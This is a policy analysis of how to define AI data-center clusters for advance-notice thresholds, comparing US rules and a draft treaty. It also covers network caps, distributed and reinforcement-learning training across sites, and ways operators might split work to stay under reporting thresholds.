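A site has no traffic to measure before it opens, but its operator has to design the network and order the parts months ahead. AI data centers generally have separate networks for different jobs, though nacicankaya points out that there is no standard layout and that some operators merge two of the networks. The front-end network carries users' requests and administrators' commands. The storage network carries training data, checkpoints and models. The compute network connects the chips to each other and is the one that carries gradients.

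The size of the compute network is the clearest sign of training capacity in a set of plans. In a design guide for Lenovo servers, Cisco describes the adapters that connect chips across servers as optional for pure inference, but recommends at least 200 Gb/s per chip for training and fine-tuning. An order for tens of thousands of chips without these adapters would suggest that the site will be used for inference, at least at first.

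Switch orders differ even more. The switch in Cisco's guide has 64 ports of 400 Gb/s each. If half the ports on each switch connect to chips, the 20,000 GB200s at the illustrative site of 50,000 H100-equivalents need 625 switches for the lowest tier of a full compute network, plus several hundred for the tiers above. At nacicankaya's rate of about 0.77 Gb/s for every 256 chips, all the answers leaving the site would total about 60 Gb/s. A single port could carry this traffic even if the newer chips produced five times as many tokens. A real inference site needs more switches than this for storage, administration and spare capacity, but fewer than a thousand.

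This evidence is useful mainly when the operator has not ordered the switches. DeepSeek's inference cluster connected all its chips to each other, so it would have looked like a training cluster on paper. If the other parties saw a large order for switches, they could conclude that the site would be able to train, but not what the operator planned to do with it. That is enough for a threshold based on physical capacity, but companies like DeepSeek would have to report an inference site under the lower training threshold because they had chosen an efficient way to serve their models.

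Orders show how much equipment an operator bought, but the other parties need the cabling plan to see where it will go. Copper cables work at these speeds only over a few meters, so links that leave a rack are nearly always optical fiber. An inspector who visits shortly before opening can count the fibers that leave each pod and compare them with the plan, without learning anything about the models or data. Empty cable trays, unused ports and floor space reserved for switches would suggest that the operator intends to expand the network later, although a careful builder leaves some room for growth anyway.

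Optical circuit switches make a cabling plan less informative because they can redirect light from one fiber to another. The design in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* allows them up to 50 milliseconds to change a connection. If every pod has fibers running to such a switch, the operator can connect any pod to any other without moving a cable. The parties would have to treat all the pods on that switch as connected, unless they controlled how the operator set the switch.

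Because an operator could add links after the site opens, inspectors would have to repeat the fiber count, or cameras would have to cover the places where new cables would go. A cap on an already fast network needs such monitoring from the first day, so the operator would have to agree to the monitoring and order the equipment before opening.

None of this works unless someone outside the company sees the plans, so an operator that wants the higher threshold because of its network must submit the design to its government, and the other parties must have some way to check it. This is already a form of advance notice. The short notice suggested earlier for every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents could serve this purpose. It would need to state only the number of chips in each pod, the total bandwidth leaving each pod on all networks, and whether the installed equipment or a cap limits that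 bandwidth.

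## Defining a cluster by chips, memory, bandwidth and power

Anyone who writes a notification threshold has to say which chips count together. Otherwise, an operator could keep a site of 50,000 H100-equivalents under a threshold of 10,000 by presenting it as ten clusters of 5,000. American officials and treaty drafters have written several definitions since 2023. They differ on link speed, location and memory, but none sets a separate, higher threshold for inference.

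### Two American definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make companies report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own technical conditions, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network running at over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and had a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

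BIS, part of the Commerce Department, proposed a lasting version in the Federal Register (2024). It kept the 10^20 figure, raised the network speed to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the single-site test, so two campuses with a fast enough link could form one cluster. Machines would count together if they were "transitively connected", meaning that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even if A and C have no direct link.

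At 16-bit precision, the line works out to

10^20 ÷ (990 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s

But neither text specifies a precision. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits, which halves the number of chips needed to about 50,000. At the 4-bit rate that Google quotes for its TPU 8t, fewer than 8,000 chips would be enough, and a single pod holds 9,600. BIS did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and it excluded "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and lets chip makers advertise double the speed.

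The network test is also ambiguous, because BIS didn't say whether to measure each link or the total bandwidth leaving a machine. A typical H100 server has eight 400 Gbit/s adapters, one for each chip, and exceeds the 300 Gbit/s threshold on either reading. With 200 Gbit/s adapters, which Cisco's guide treats as sufficient for training, each link falls below the threshold, but the server's total is 1,600 Gbit/s. If the test applied to each link, a company could have built a training network of any size with these adapters without reporting the cluster, although it would still have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations. The order's threshold of 100 Gbit/s would have covered these adapters, but not ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet, which doesn't exceed it. In the earlier example of a 128-chip pod, Ethernet of that speed still allowed training at about 60% of the normal pace.

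Both texts measure a cluster by its theoretical maximum capacity for training. On the most natural reading, a site full of general-purpose chips would count even if it were used only for inference, because the measure depends on what the chips could do. Only sites whose chips can't train would be exempt, and few such chips exist.

BIS's proposal is also the closest American model for advance notice. Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. A report due on April 15 would have listed clusters planned up to October 15, and a cluster planned for October 16 would have first appeared in the July report. A company that planned well ahead would therefore have given three to six months' notice. But if it decided on April 16 to acquire a cluster and had it by July 14, the government would have learned of it afterwards. Hardly anyone can build a 100,000-chip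 site that fast, but a company can lease one, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

BIS never put the proposal into force. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, listed the proposal as unfinished that November. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

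### A draft treaty with one line for every use

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, about 6,000 times lower. Chips count together if they share a location, if the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if their owner has networked them to work on the same job. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are therefore a cluster even if no cable connects them. Two such servers are not, because the total must exceed 16 chips.

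The draft adds up the bandwidth of all the links, so an operator with chips in many places can't escape the definition by using slow connections. Three hundred links of 100 Mbit/s, for example, count as 30 Gbit/s. Chips can perform more operations per second at lower precision, so the draft uses total processing performance, the measure in BIS's 2026 export rule, which also accounts for the number of bits. An H100 gets the same score at 8 bits as at 16 because it performs twice as many operations with half as many bits.

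The draft restricts training far more than inference. Parties would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, and inspectors would have to approve any other training above 10^22 FLOP. Companies could keep running existing models under supervision. But governments would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents whose chips "could be configured for training or running AIs", including clusters used only for inference.

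Whether a site is used for training or inference becomes relevant after it is registered. The treaty's technical body could then limit the bandwidth between the site's chips to separate permitted inference from prohibited training, and it could monitor former frontier training sites more closely than others. The register would list each cluster's chips and interconnects, which would help the body choose where to apply these measures.

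This approach counts against separate thresholds, but it serves an unusually strict aim. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress toward superintelligence, and they chose 16 chips to fit their training limits. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. If the parties banned only runs above 10^26 FLOP and wanted the same two-year margin, the threshold would be 100 times higher, at 1,600 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the illustrative training threshold, would reach 10^26 FLOP in just under four months at the same precision and utilization.

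The drafters also considered how easily governments could find data centers of different sizes. They describe sites with 100,000 chips as easy to locate and those with 10,000 as probably easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. One option they discuss is to register sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. An agreement that required only advance notice could stop at the second stage and still cover most of what states can check for themselves.

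### One pod against the training limits

The draft's low line looks less extreme beside the network cap, which doesn't limit training inside a pod. In 90 days at 40% utilization, one pod of 128 H100s performs

128 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

This is nearly four times the draft's limit on further training of existing models. The table compares the same pod with all three limits, first at these settings and then at the faster ones the drafters used for 16 chips.

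| Limit in the draft | Time at 16 bits, 40% utilization | Time at 8 bits, 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP: inspectors must approve the run | 2.3 days | 22 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP: ban on further training of existing models | 23 days | 9 days |
| 10^24 FLOP: ban on new training runs | 7.5 months | 3 months |

Memory wouldn't prevent such a run, because the pod's roughly 10 terabytes are enough to train the 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example.

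A higher threshold for a site of capped pods could therefore be justified under one agreement and not under another. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, a single pod would need 25 years to reach it even at the faster settings, so the cap between pods is effective. If the limit is 10^24, the operator of a site with 400 such pods could complete 400 separate runs of that size within a few months.

Drafters should also state the size of a pod in H100-equivalents. If an agreement allowed pods of "128 chips", an operator could fill them with GB200s, each equivalent to 2.53 H100s. Such a pod would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days at 16-bit precision, two and a half times as fast as a pod of 128 H100s.

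### Memory as a second test

In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026), a MIRI researcher announced that the draft's definition now covers any cluster with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes between them. The researcher had simulated secret training across many small, unregistered sites. According to MIRI, the memory test nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and requires five times as many sites.

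The memory test affects some chips more than others. The table gives the largest number of each chip that an owner could keep together without registering them. The figures for Google's chips assume that their highest score is their 4-bit rate multiplied by four.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Limit from computing power | Limit from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 16 chips | 16 chips |
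| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 16 chips | 9 chips |
| Google TPU 8t (training) | 216 GB | 5 chips | 5 chips |
| Google TPU 8i (inference) | 288 GB | 6 chips | 4 chips |

The new test leaves the limit for Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, unchanged and lowers the limit for its inference chip, the TPU 8i, by a third. Inference chips tend to have more memory relative to their arithmetic speed. If drafters scaled both tests up to a notification threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the memory threshold would be 800 terabytes. An operator would then have to report a site of TPU 8i chips at about 7,100 H100-equivalents of computing power, but would not have to report a site of TPU 8t chips until it reached 10,000.

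A memory test would mostly add inference sites to the list, so it would have the opposite effect from a higher threshold for inference. It makes sense if the parties want to know how many copies of a model a site can run, since memory often determines that number. If they care only about large training runs at large sites, the computing test is enough.

Nvidia's Groq chips are an exception because they have so little memory. Ten racks, with 2,560 chips, would hold 1,280 gigabytes and stay below the memory threshold. They could still exceed the computing threshold, which alone would require registration.

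Versions without the memory test are still in circulation. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, an online copy of the draft's definitions, has only the computing test, as does the summary in the 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues. With the memory test added, the three definitions compare as follows:

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | BIS proposal (2024) | Scher and colleagues, as amended (2026) |
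|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20 operations per second | Over 16 H100-equivalents |
| Memory | No test | No test | Over 1,280 GB is enough |
| Links | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s in total is enough |
| Location | Single data center | Any | Same location is enough |
| Inference sites | Included if the chips can train | Included if the chips can train | Included |

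### What "contiguous" could mean

A threshold for "contiguous" chips would be ambiguous, although it sounds simpler than any of these definitions, because the word could refer to a room, a building, a campus or a network. For example, a company might have two campuses 80 kilometers apart, joined by a fast fiber link, each with three buildings of four rooms and 4,000 H100-equivalents per room. The contiguous total would be 4,000 H100-equivalents if counted by room, 16,000 by building, 48,000 by campus and 96,000 by network.

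| Reading of "contiguous" | H100-equivalents counted together | Above 10,000? | Above 50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room | 4,000 | No | No |
| One building | 16,000 | Yes | No |
| One campus | 48,000 | Yes | No |
| Both campuses, as one network | 96,000 | Yes | Yes |

The company has 96,000 H100-equivalents in total. If the parties count by room, it reports nothing. If they count by building, it sends six notices under the training threshold and none under the inference threshold. It reaches the inference threshold only if they count the whole network. Even then, the total is about 9.5 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, just below the American threshold.

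A room is the worst unit for defining a cluster, because cables can pass through walls and walls are cheap to add. Counting by building is better, but it gives companies a reason to put up several medium-sized buildings instead of one large one. A campus is harder to disguise, because shared substations and cooling plants appear on building plans and many are visible from the air. A data center survey that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed in November 2026 treats a campus as one facility if its buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

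Counting chips by network fits training best, because a job can use whichever chips have fast enough links to one another. Microsoft, for example, has built dedicated fiber connections between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia. But this definition needs a minimum link speed, since the internet connects nearly every data center to every other. An operator could also avoid having two sites counted together by leaving the fiber link between them unused until after the notice period. Drafters could handle both problems by joining conditions with "or", as the draft treaty does, and counting chips together if they are on one campus or if planned links between campuses exceed a set speed. They would also have to ignore ownership, or two subsidiaries could each declare half a campus.

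### The interconnect limit that BIS dropped

BIS tried using link speed to single out chips for large AI systems, but dropped the criterion after a year. In October 2022 it began requiring licenses to export chips to China if they had a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links. Both exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100, so they fell outside the rule. In October 2023 BIS removed the interconnect test and relied on processing performance, adding a measure of performance per unit of chip area, so the A800 and H800 then needed licenses too.

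DeepSeek showed what a company could do with the slower chips. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days of continuous work. Scher and colleagues put the total at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the draft's ban, and estimate about 4 × 10^24 for R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. The V3 figures imply

(3 × 10^24) ÷ (2.8 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 300 trillion operations per second

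for each chip, or 30% of the 16-bit peak. The examples above assume 40% for chips with full-speed links. The comparison is a little generous to the H800, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is higher.

DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the slow links. They sent each token's data to at most four servers and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. This used up some computing power and took a lot of engineering, but they still produced one of the strongest models of its time.

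The episode is good evidence that a moderate limit on link speed won't stop a capable developer, but it is little evidence of what a strict limit would do. Nvidia had slowed only the links inside each server. DeepSeek's servers still had a 400 Gbit/s network adapter for every chip, which is 400,000 times the 1 megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart would allow an entire pod. The chips would also have passed both American network tests easily.

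One manufacturer quickly designed a product to fit just under a numerical limit, and operators could design data centers to fall just under a network threshold. The parties should therefore count all of a site's chips unless its links are far too slow for training.

### Lines drawn in megawatts

Several recent American measures set their thresholds by electric power, which avoids questions about precision and link speed. At 0.7 to 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the range from the earlier estimates, one megawatt (MW) supplies about 1,000 to 1,400 H100-equivalents and 50 MW supplies about 50,000 to 70,000. These numbers are somewhat lower if the threshold includes power for cooling.

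The EIA has proposed the lowest threshold. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency would survey every US data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment once a year from 2027, and expects 1,400 replies. The threshold applies to ordinary data centers as well as AI sites, so it doesn't separate training from inference. The agency hasn't published the questions and could still ask what the computers do. In its voluntary pilot surveys, EIA (2026) asked about topics such as energy sources, electricity use and site characteristics.

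Two grid measures use a threshold of 50 MW. 商傳媒 reports that federal energy regulators have approved a requirement for utilities to list customers of that size in a register of large loads. The organization that sets reliability standards for the North American grid has proposed rules for data centers of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. Both thresholds depend on the size of the load, regardless of whether the chips are used for training or inference, although training's power swings would give grid officials some reason to treat it separately.

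A bill in Congress, H.R. 9183, would apply the same threshold to training and inference. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) says the bill, introduced in June 2026, would require operators to report their environmental impact every year. It covers any facility or connected group above 50 MW that houses equipment for AI training, inference or deployment. President Trump's July 2025 permitting order also covers both uses and lists others. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new load for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". Because the definition includes all four uses, officials don't have to decide whether a site that produces training examples is doing inference.

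These lawmakers and officials had no reason to separate training from inference, because a megawatt puts much the same strain on the grid and the environment in both cases. Their choices are weak evidence about what an AI agreement should do, but they do show that a single threshold can work across the whole industry and that reporting can take little time. The EIA expects its form to take each respondent about nine hours a year. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or more than 300 hours each. Much of that time would have gone into answering questions about models, safety tests and security, which a short notice about a building could leave out.

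Other states would learn little in advance from most of these measures. The EIA would collect data for the previous year, and H.R. 9183 requires annual reports on environmental impact. Only the permitting order covers projects at the planning stage, and developers apply under it because they want faster approval. The EIA would also keep individual answers confidential and publish only totals. A government that wanted to share a planned site's location and size would probably need a separate form and a law permitting the disclosure.

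## Training that needs little communication between sites or pods

Large training runs ordinarily need fast links across the whole cluster. Definitions that count chips by network depend on this, and so do caps on the links between pods. Home internet connections typically upload about 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Training a model like DeepSeek's V3 over them in the ordinary way would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). But developers have found ways to exchange data much less often, which makes fast links less necessary.

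### How separate groups train one model

The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each group of chips receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. It then trains alone for a number of steps and updates only its own copy, so the copies drift apart. At the end of the round, each group subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with, and the groups average the results:

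average change = sum of (starting weights − new weights) ÷ number of groups

All the groups use this average to update the starting weights and begin the next round from the same model. If they exchange data every 100 steps instead of every step, they send a hundredth as much. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo lost only a little performance with up to 500 steps between exchanges.

Compression reduces the traffic further. A group can use fewer bits for each number, or send only the largest changes and add the rest to its next update. It can also send one part of the model at a time while it continues training, so its chips don't sit idle.

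Communicating less makes training less efficient. Groups that train on different data pull the model in somewhat different directions, and averaging loses part of their progress. Epoch AI estimates from earlier experiments that going from one group to eight has about the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If that pattern held, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) stresses that such methods change how developers can use computing power without reducing the amount they need. In most versions, each group also has to hold the whole model, so it still needs fast links among its own chips.

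### The largest runs so far

The largest published run over ordinary internet connections is the one that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe. About 20 groups of chips at a time trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight and token, the total is

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about half the lowest proposed limit on a training run, and 1/200 of 10^26. Each group trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, a similar run in 2024, trained a model one-seventh the size, and its groups paused for more than eight minutes at each exchange.

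The finished model is roughly as good as older models of its size trained in single data centers. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. This is a rough comparison because the models differ in their training data as well as their network connections, but the run is good evidence that slow links do not ruin a model of this size.

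Covenant also makes one of the assumptions behind network caps look more realistic. Its groups exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, measured against gradients at four bytes per number. Against the two-byte gradients in the earlier Llama 3.1 example, the two methods together cut traffic about 2,200-fold. Scher and Thiergart assumed a 10,000-fold cut when they chose their cap of 1 Mbit/s. With Covenant's reduction, a 128-chip pod training Llama would send about 60 MB (480 Mbit) per second, which is nearly 500 times Scher and Thiergart's cap but only half of Lucid Computing's looser cap of 1 Gbit/s.

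Newer public runs have been smaller. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. This took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of Covenant's total. The advance was splitting each copy of the model among contributors, so nobody had to hold all of it. The run processed 63% as many tokens as a single cluster of H100s with the same computing power would have. *SPICE* (November 2026) found that when bandwidth is limited, groups train better if they send fewer numbers to more partners.

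Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less computation than the leading models. The computation used in these runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, and at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. A government or large company with several data centers already has the chips, so this obstacle is a poor guide to what it could do.

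### Google's work across data centers

Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google used this approach to train a model with 12 billion weights across its own data centers in four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Data centers can often get such speeds from existing connections. The run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. In a simulation of eight data centers, the approach needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training.

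The groups in this system never wait for each other. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and a group that has broken down rejoins later. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that models with up to 9 billion weights scored about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained models. Compressing each number to four bits made almost no difference, but compressing to two bits raised the model's error by 32%. Covenant's groups used two bits, with a method that saved the lost detail for later rounds.

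Google's main aim was reliability. In a very large cluster some chip is nearly always failing, and in conventional training one failure can hold up all the other chips. In a simulation of failures among 1.2 million chips, eight independent groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could continue without its failed parts. A company might therefore divide its training into loosely connected groups even if it had one enormous site and no agreement to evade. If this became common, a weak network between groups would no longer be evidence that a site was for inference.

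The same researchers tested whether a training run could borrow spare chips. They simulated a day-and-night cycle in which a run with four groups grew to 16 whenever chips were free. It finished in 62% of the normal time with no clear loss of quality, while a conventional run with the same extra chips took 80%. DeepSeek moved servers from inference to training overnight within one system. With Google's method, an operator could do something similar across several inference sites that serve users during the day. The researchers used a model with only 2 billion weights, so how well this works for a leading model is unknown.

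Large companies already train across several sites. Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the data centers are not public. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI gives the example of a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. The dozen sites would average more than 800 megawatts each. A state would have to report all of them under any threshold considered so far, so distributed training at this scale poses little problem for advance notice.

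### When sites below the threshold work together

The difficulty lies with smaller sites. Most definitions of a cluster that rely on link speed would exclude Google's four regions, because their links were far slower than the 300 Gbit/s in BIS's proposal or the 100 Gbit/s in President Biden's executive order. Even four links of 5 Gbit/s would total only 20 Gbit/s, below the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s. The draft would still count the chips together because their owner had networked them to work on one job. But that condition depends on the owner's plans, which other states can't check before the sites open.

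Suppose a state has eight inference sites of 49,000 H100-equivalents, each just below the illustrative inference threshold. If dividing the work among eight groups costs a factor of 1.5, together they can do the work of

8 × 49,000 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 261,000

If training across sites takes 1.5 times as much compute as training in one cluster, eight sites with about 50,000 H100-equivalents each would match a single cluster of about 270,000. At 40% utilization, they would match a single-cluster run of 10^26 FLOP in about 11 days, whereas one site would need two months. Eight sites just below the training threshold of 10,000 would need about 55 days. A low threshold therefore doesn't prevent unreported sites from training together, but it greatly reduces the compute each can contribute. These times are rough because the factor of 1.5 comes from experiments with far smaller models.

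Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, and concluded that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small sites. Developers who are free to train will probably use a few large data centers because that is more efficient, but a state that wants to hide a forbidden run has a reason to spread it out.

### A simulation of small groups on ordinary internet links

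Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated what such a run might cost. The paper describes a simulation, so nobody trained a model. The imagined developer has many small groups of chips, each below the draft treaty's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, and up to two years to finish. These are the estimated hardware costs of a run equivalent to 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster:

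| Speed of each group's internet link | Estimated hardware cost |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | $13 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | $19 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | $31 million |
| 30 Mbit/s | $119 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | $2.8 billion |

At 100 Mbit/s, which is slower than the average American download speed, the run costs about three times as much as in one cluster. That would put off most companies but not a determined government. Slowing the links from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s multiplies the cost by 2.4, and slowing them to 10 Mbit/s multiplies it by another 90.

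The developer would get a somewhat worse model than expected from 10^25 FLOP of training. Small groups have little memory, so the model has to be smaller than is ideal for that much training. Rahman estimates that a well-planned run in a single cluster could use 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP to match the quality of a model trained this way at 100 Mbit/s.

Rahman's estimates go well beyond the evidence. Rahman fitted the main efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 groups and models of up to 16 billion weights, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many groups. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text to train on, will accept years of exposure to informants and inspections, and loses no time to late or broken machines. However, Rahman initially underestimated compression, assuming that developers could compress updates only 16-fold, and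 updated the assumption after Covenant-72B achieved 146-fold compression with little loss of quality. The finding that such a run is possible at 10^25 FLOP is therefore more reliable than any of the prices, and Rahman considers the figures above 10^26 FLOP substantially uncertain.

### Why a tighter cap can still work

Rahman thinks bandwidth caps would probably fail to stop this kind of training, whereas Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who tested a cap on real chips in July 2026, call the idea promising. Their conclusions differ because they consider different situations. Rahman asks whether regulators can ignore small groups of chips that have only ordinary internet links. A cap is of little use against undeclared groups, because governments can't realistically slow down everyone's internet. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume a declared site, where a verifier can hold the links far below normal speeds.

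Their limit of 1 MB per second is 8 Mbit/s, slightly below the slowest link in the table (10 Mbit/s), and Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mbit/s is a tenth of that link's speed. The simulation gives some support to strict caps, because costs already rise steeply as links slow to speeds just above the caps. It also shows that an agreement should not give a site a higher threshold merely because the connections between its pods are no faster than ordinary internet.

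But the simulated costs do not apply to a declared site with larger pods. On the same rough assumptions, one of Google's 9,600-chip TPU 8t pods could reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten days with no outside link, so the $2.8 billion estimate is irrelevant to an operator that has one. Even a pod of 128 H100s has about eight times the computing power of any group in Rahman's scenarios, and at least two and a half times the memory. With larger pods, developers need fewer of them for the same run, so they lose less when they average the updates, and each pod can hold a larger model, but more chips have to share each link. To estimate how much a cap would slow training, drafters would need a new simulation for the pod size they plan to allow.

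### Reinforcement learning across two sites

Pre-training is the hardest stage of development to spread over slow links. Kryś and colleagues consider post-training particularly well suited to slow links, largely because reinforcement learning is easy to divide between sites. One site runs the model and generates attempts at a task. Another collects the scored attempts, calculates gradients and updates the weights. The first site sends text and occasionally receives a new copy of the model, but never has to exchange gradients.

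The sites don't have to stay synchronized, either. According to Epoch AI, developers often let the generating site use a version of the model two to five updates old, so it can keep working while a newer version is being sent. Sending the 812 GB of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 22 minutes at 5 Gbit/s, the upper end of the speeds in Google's test, and 18 hours at 100 Mbit/s. Developers can shorten these times by compressing the model.

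The share of inference depends on how many attempts the developer throws away. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes another six. If the developer generates n tokens for every token it trains on, the share is

inference share = 2n ÷ (2n + 6)

Generating tokens takes 25% of the training computation if the developer trains on every token and 77% if it trains on one in ten. Generation's share of chip time is higher because memory speed limits it. Chip time matters more for a notification threshold because it determines how many chips each site needs.

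More than 800 machines helped to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights in INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run by the startup Prime Intellect. The developers discarded sets of attempts that had all scored the same, because the model could not learn from them. Epoch AI reports that the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights, so inference made up about 80% of the total. Inference made up more than 99% in AlphaGo Zero, the earlier example. In 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin described reinforcement learning as a large amount of inference with a small amount of traditional training, but gave no percentage.

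INTELLECT-2 is better evidence of how the work can be divided than of how well the resulting model performs. Kryś and colleagues note that in later tests it seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They could not tell whether the slow links or a more general weakness in this kind of training caused this. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

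Synthetic data separates inference and training even further. A site can run a finished model for months to generate training examples, without needing updated weights, and another site can train on them after the first has stopped. Prime Intellect has already spread this kind of data generation over many machines in its SYNTHETIC-2 project. An inspector at a generating site would find only inference, and the operator could truthfully declare only inference, even though the output is used for training.

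### Deciding which sites belong to a training run

This division of work could hide most of a training run from a notice system with two thresholds. Suppose a developer needs four times as many chips for generating attempts as for updating weights, as in INTELLECT-2. It could generate attempts at a declared inference site with 49,000 H100-equivalents and update weights at a training site with 12,250. The state would report only the training site, so other states would learn of a fifth of the chips in the run. If the developer needed five times as many chips for generation, the training site would have 9,800, and the state would report neither site.

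A network cap would not solve this problem, because pods that only generate attempts can work under the cap. Slow links between pods are therefore a reason for a higher threshold only if the parties mainly fear pre-training.

Drafters could instead define training broadly enough to include this work. A definition that covers only sites where chips change a model's weights would miss the site that generates the training data. Erben and colleagues' test for counting training compute would include compute used to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, but generally not compute used to generate reusable synthetic data.

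A third approach is to define inference narrowly. Only a site that answers requests from users outside the developer's company would qualify for the higher threshold, and all other AI work would fall under the lower one. This goes further than any of these papers proposes, but drafters would not have to list every way a model's output can contribute to training.

| Work at the site | Training means changing weights | Erben and colleagues' test | Inference means serving outside users |
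|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions | Inference | Inference | Inference |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | Inference | Training | Training |
| Writing reusable synthetic data | Inference | Usually inference | Training |
| Running copies of a model for the company's own research | Inference | Usually inference | Training |

The last definition would put more sites under the lower threshold, including some that never contribute to a new model. It fits the aim of advance notice better, because other states may want to know about large numbers of AI copies doing research. Drafters would need a rule for mixed sites, since every operator tests its models before offering them to customers. The rule could allow internal work to use up to a set share of chip time, such as 5%.

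They would also have to decide whether a site counts as a training site if the company later trains on the answers its model gave to users there. A strict rule would count almost every commercial inference site. A rule based on why the site generated the answers would exempt these sites but would again require proof of intent. And a definition based on the operator's purpose would not cover a developer who buys millions of answers from another company's site as an ordinary customer and trains on them elsewhere. The operator might not know, so other states could learn of it only from the developer's records.

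## Checking after opening whether use matches the declaration

However the drafters define training, an operator can break a rule about use at any time after a site opens. A state that allows a higher threshold for inference sites therefore needs a way to keep checking that the chips are still doing inference. Researchers made quick progress on this in 2026. In tests on single chips and servers, they could usually tell training from inference by power use and other physical traces.

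Such checks need running chips, so they can't replace a decision made before construction. Even an instant alarm would not restore a lost notice period.

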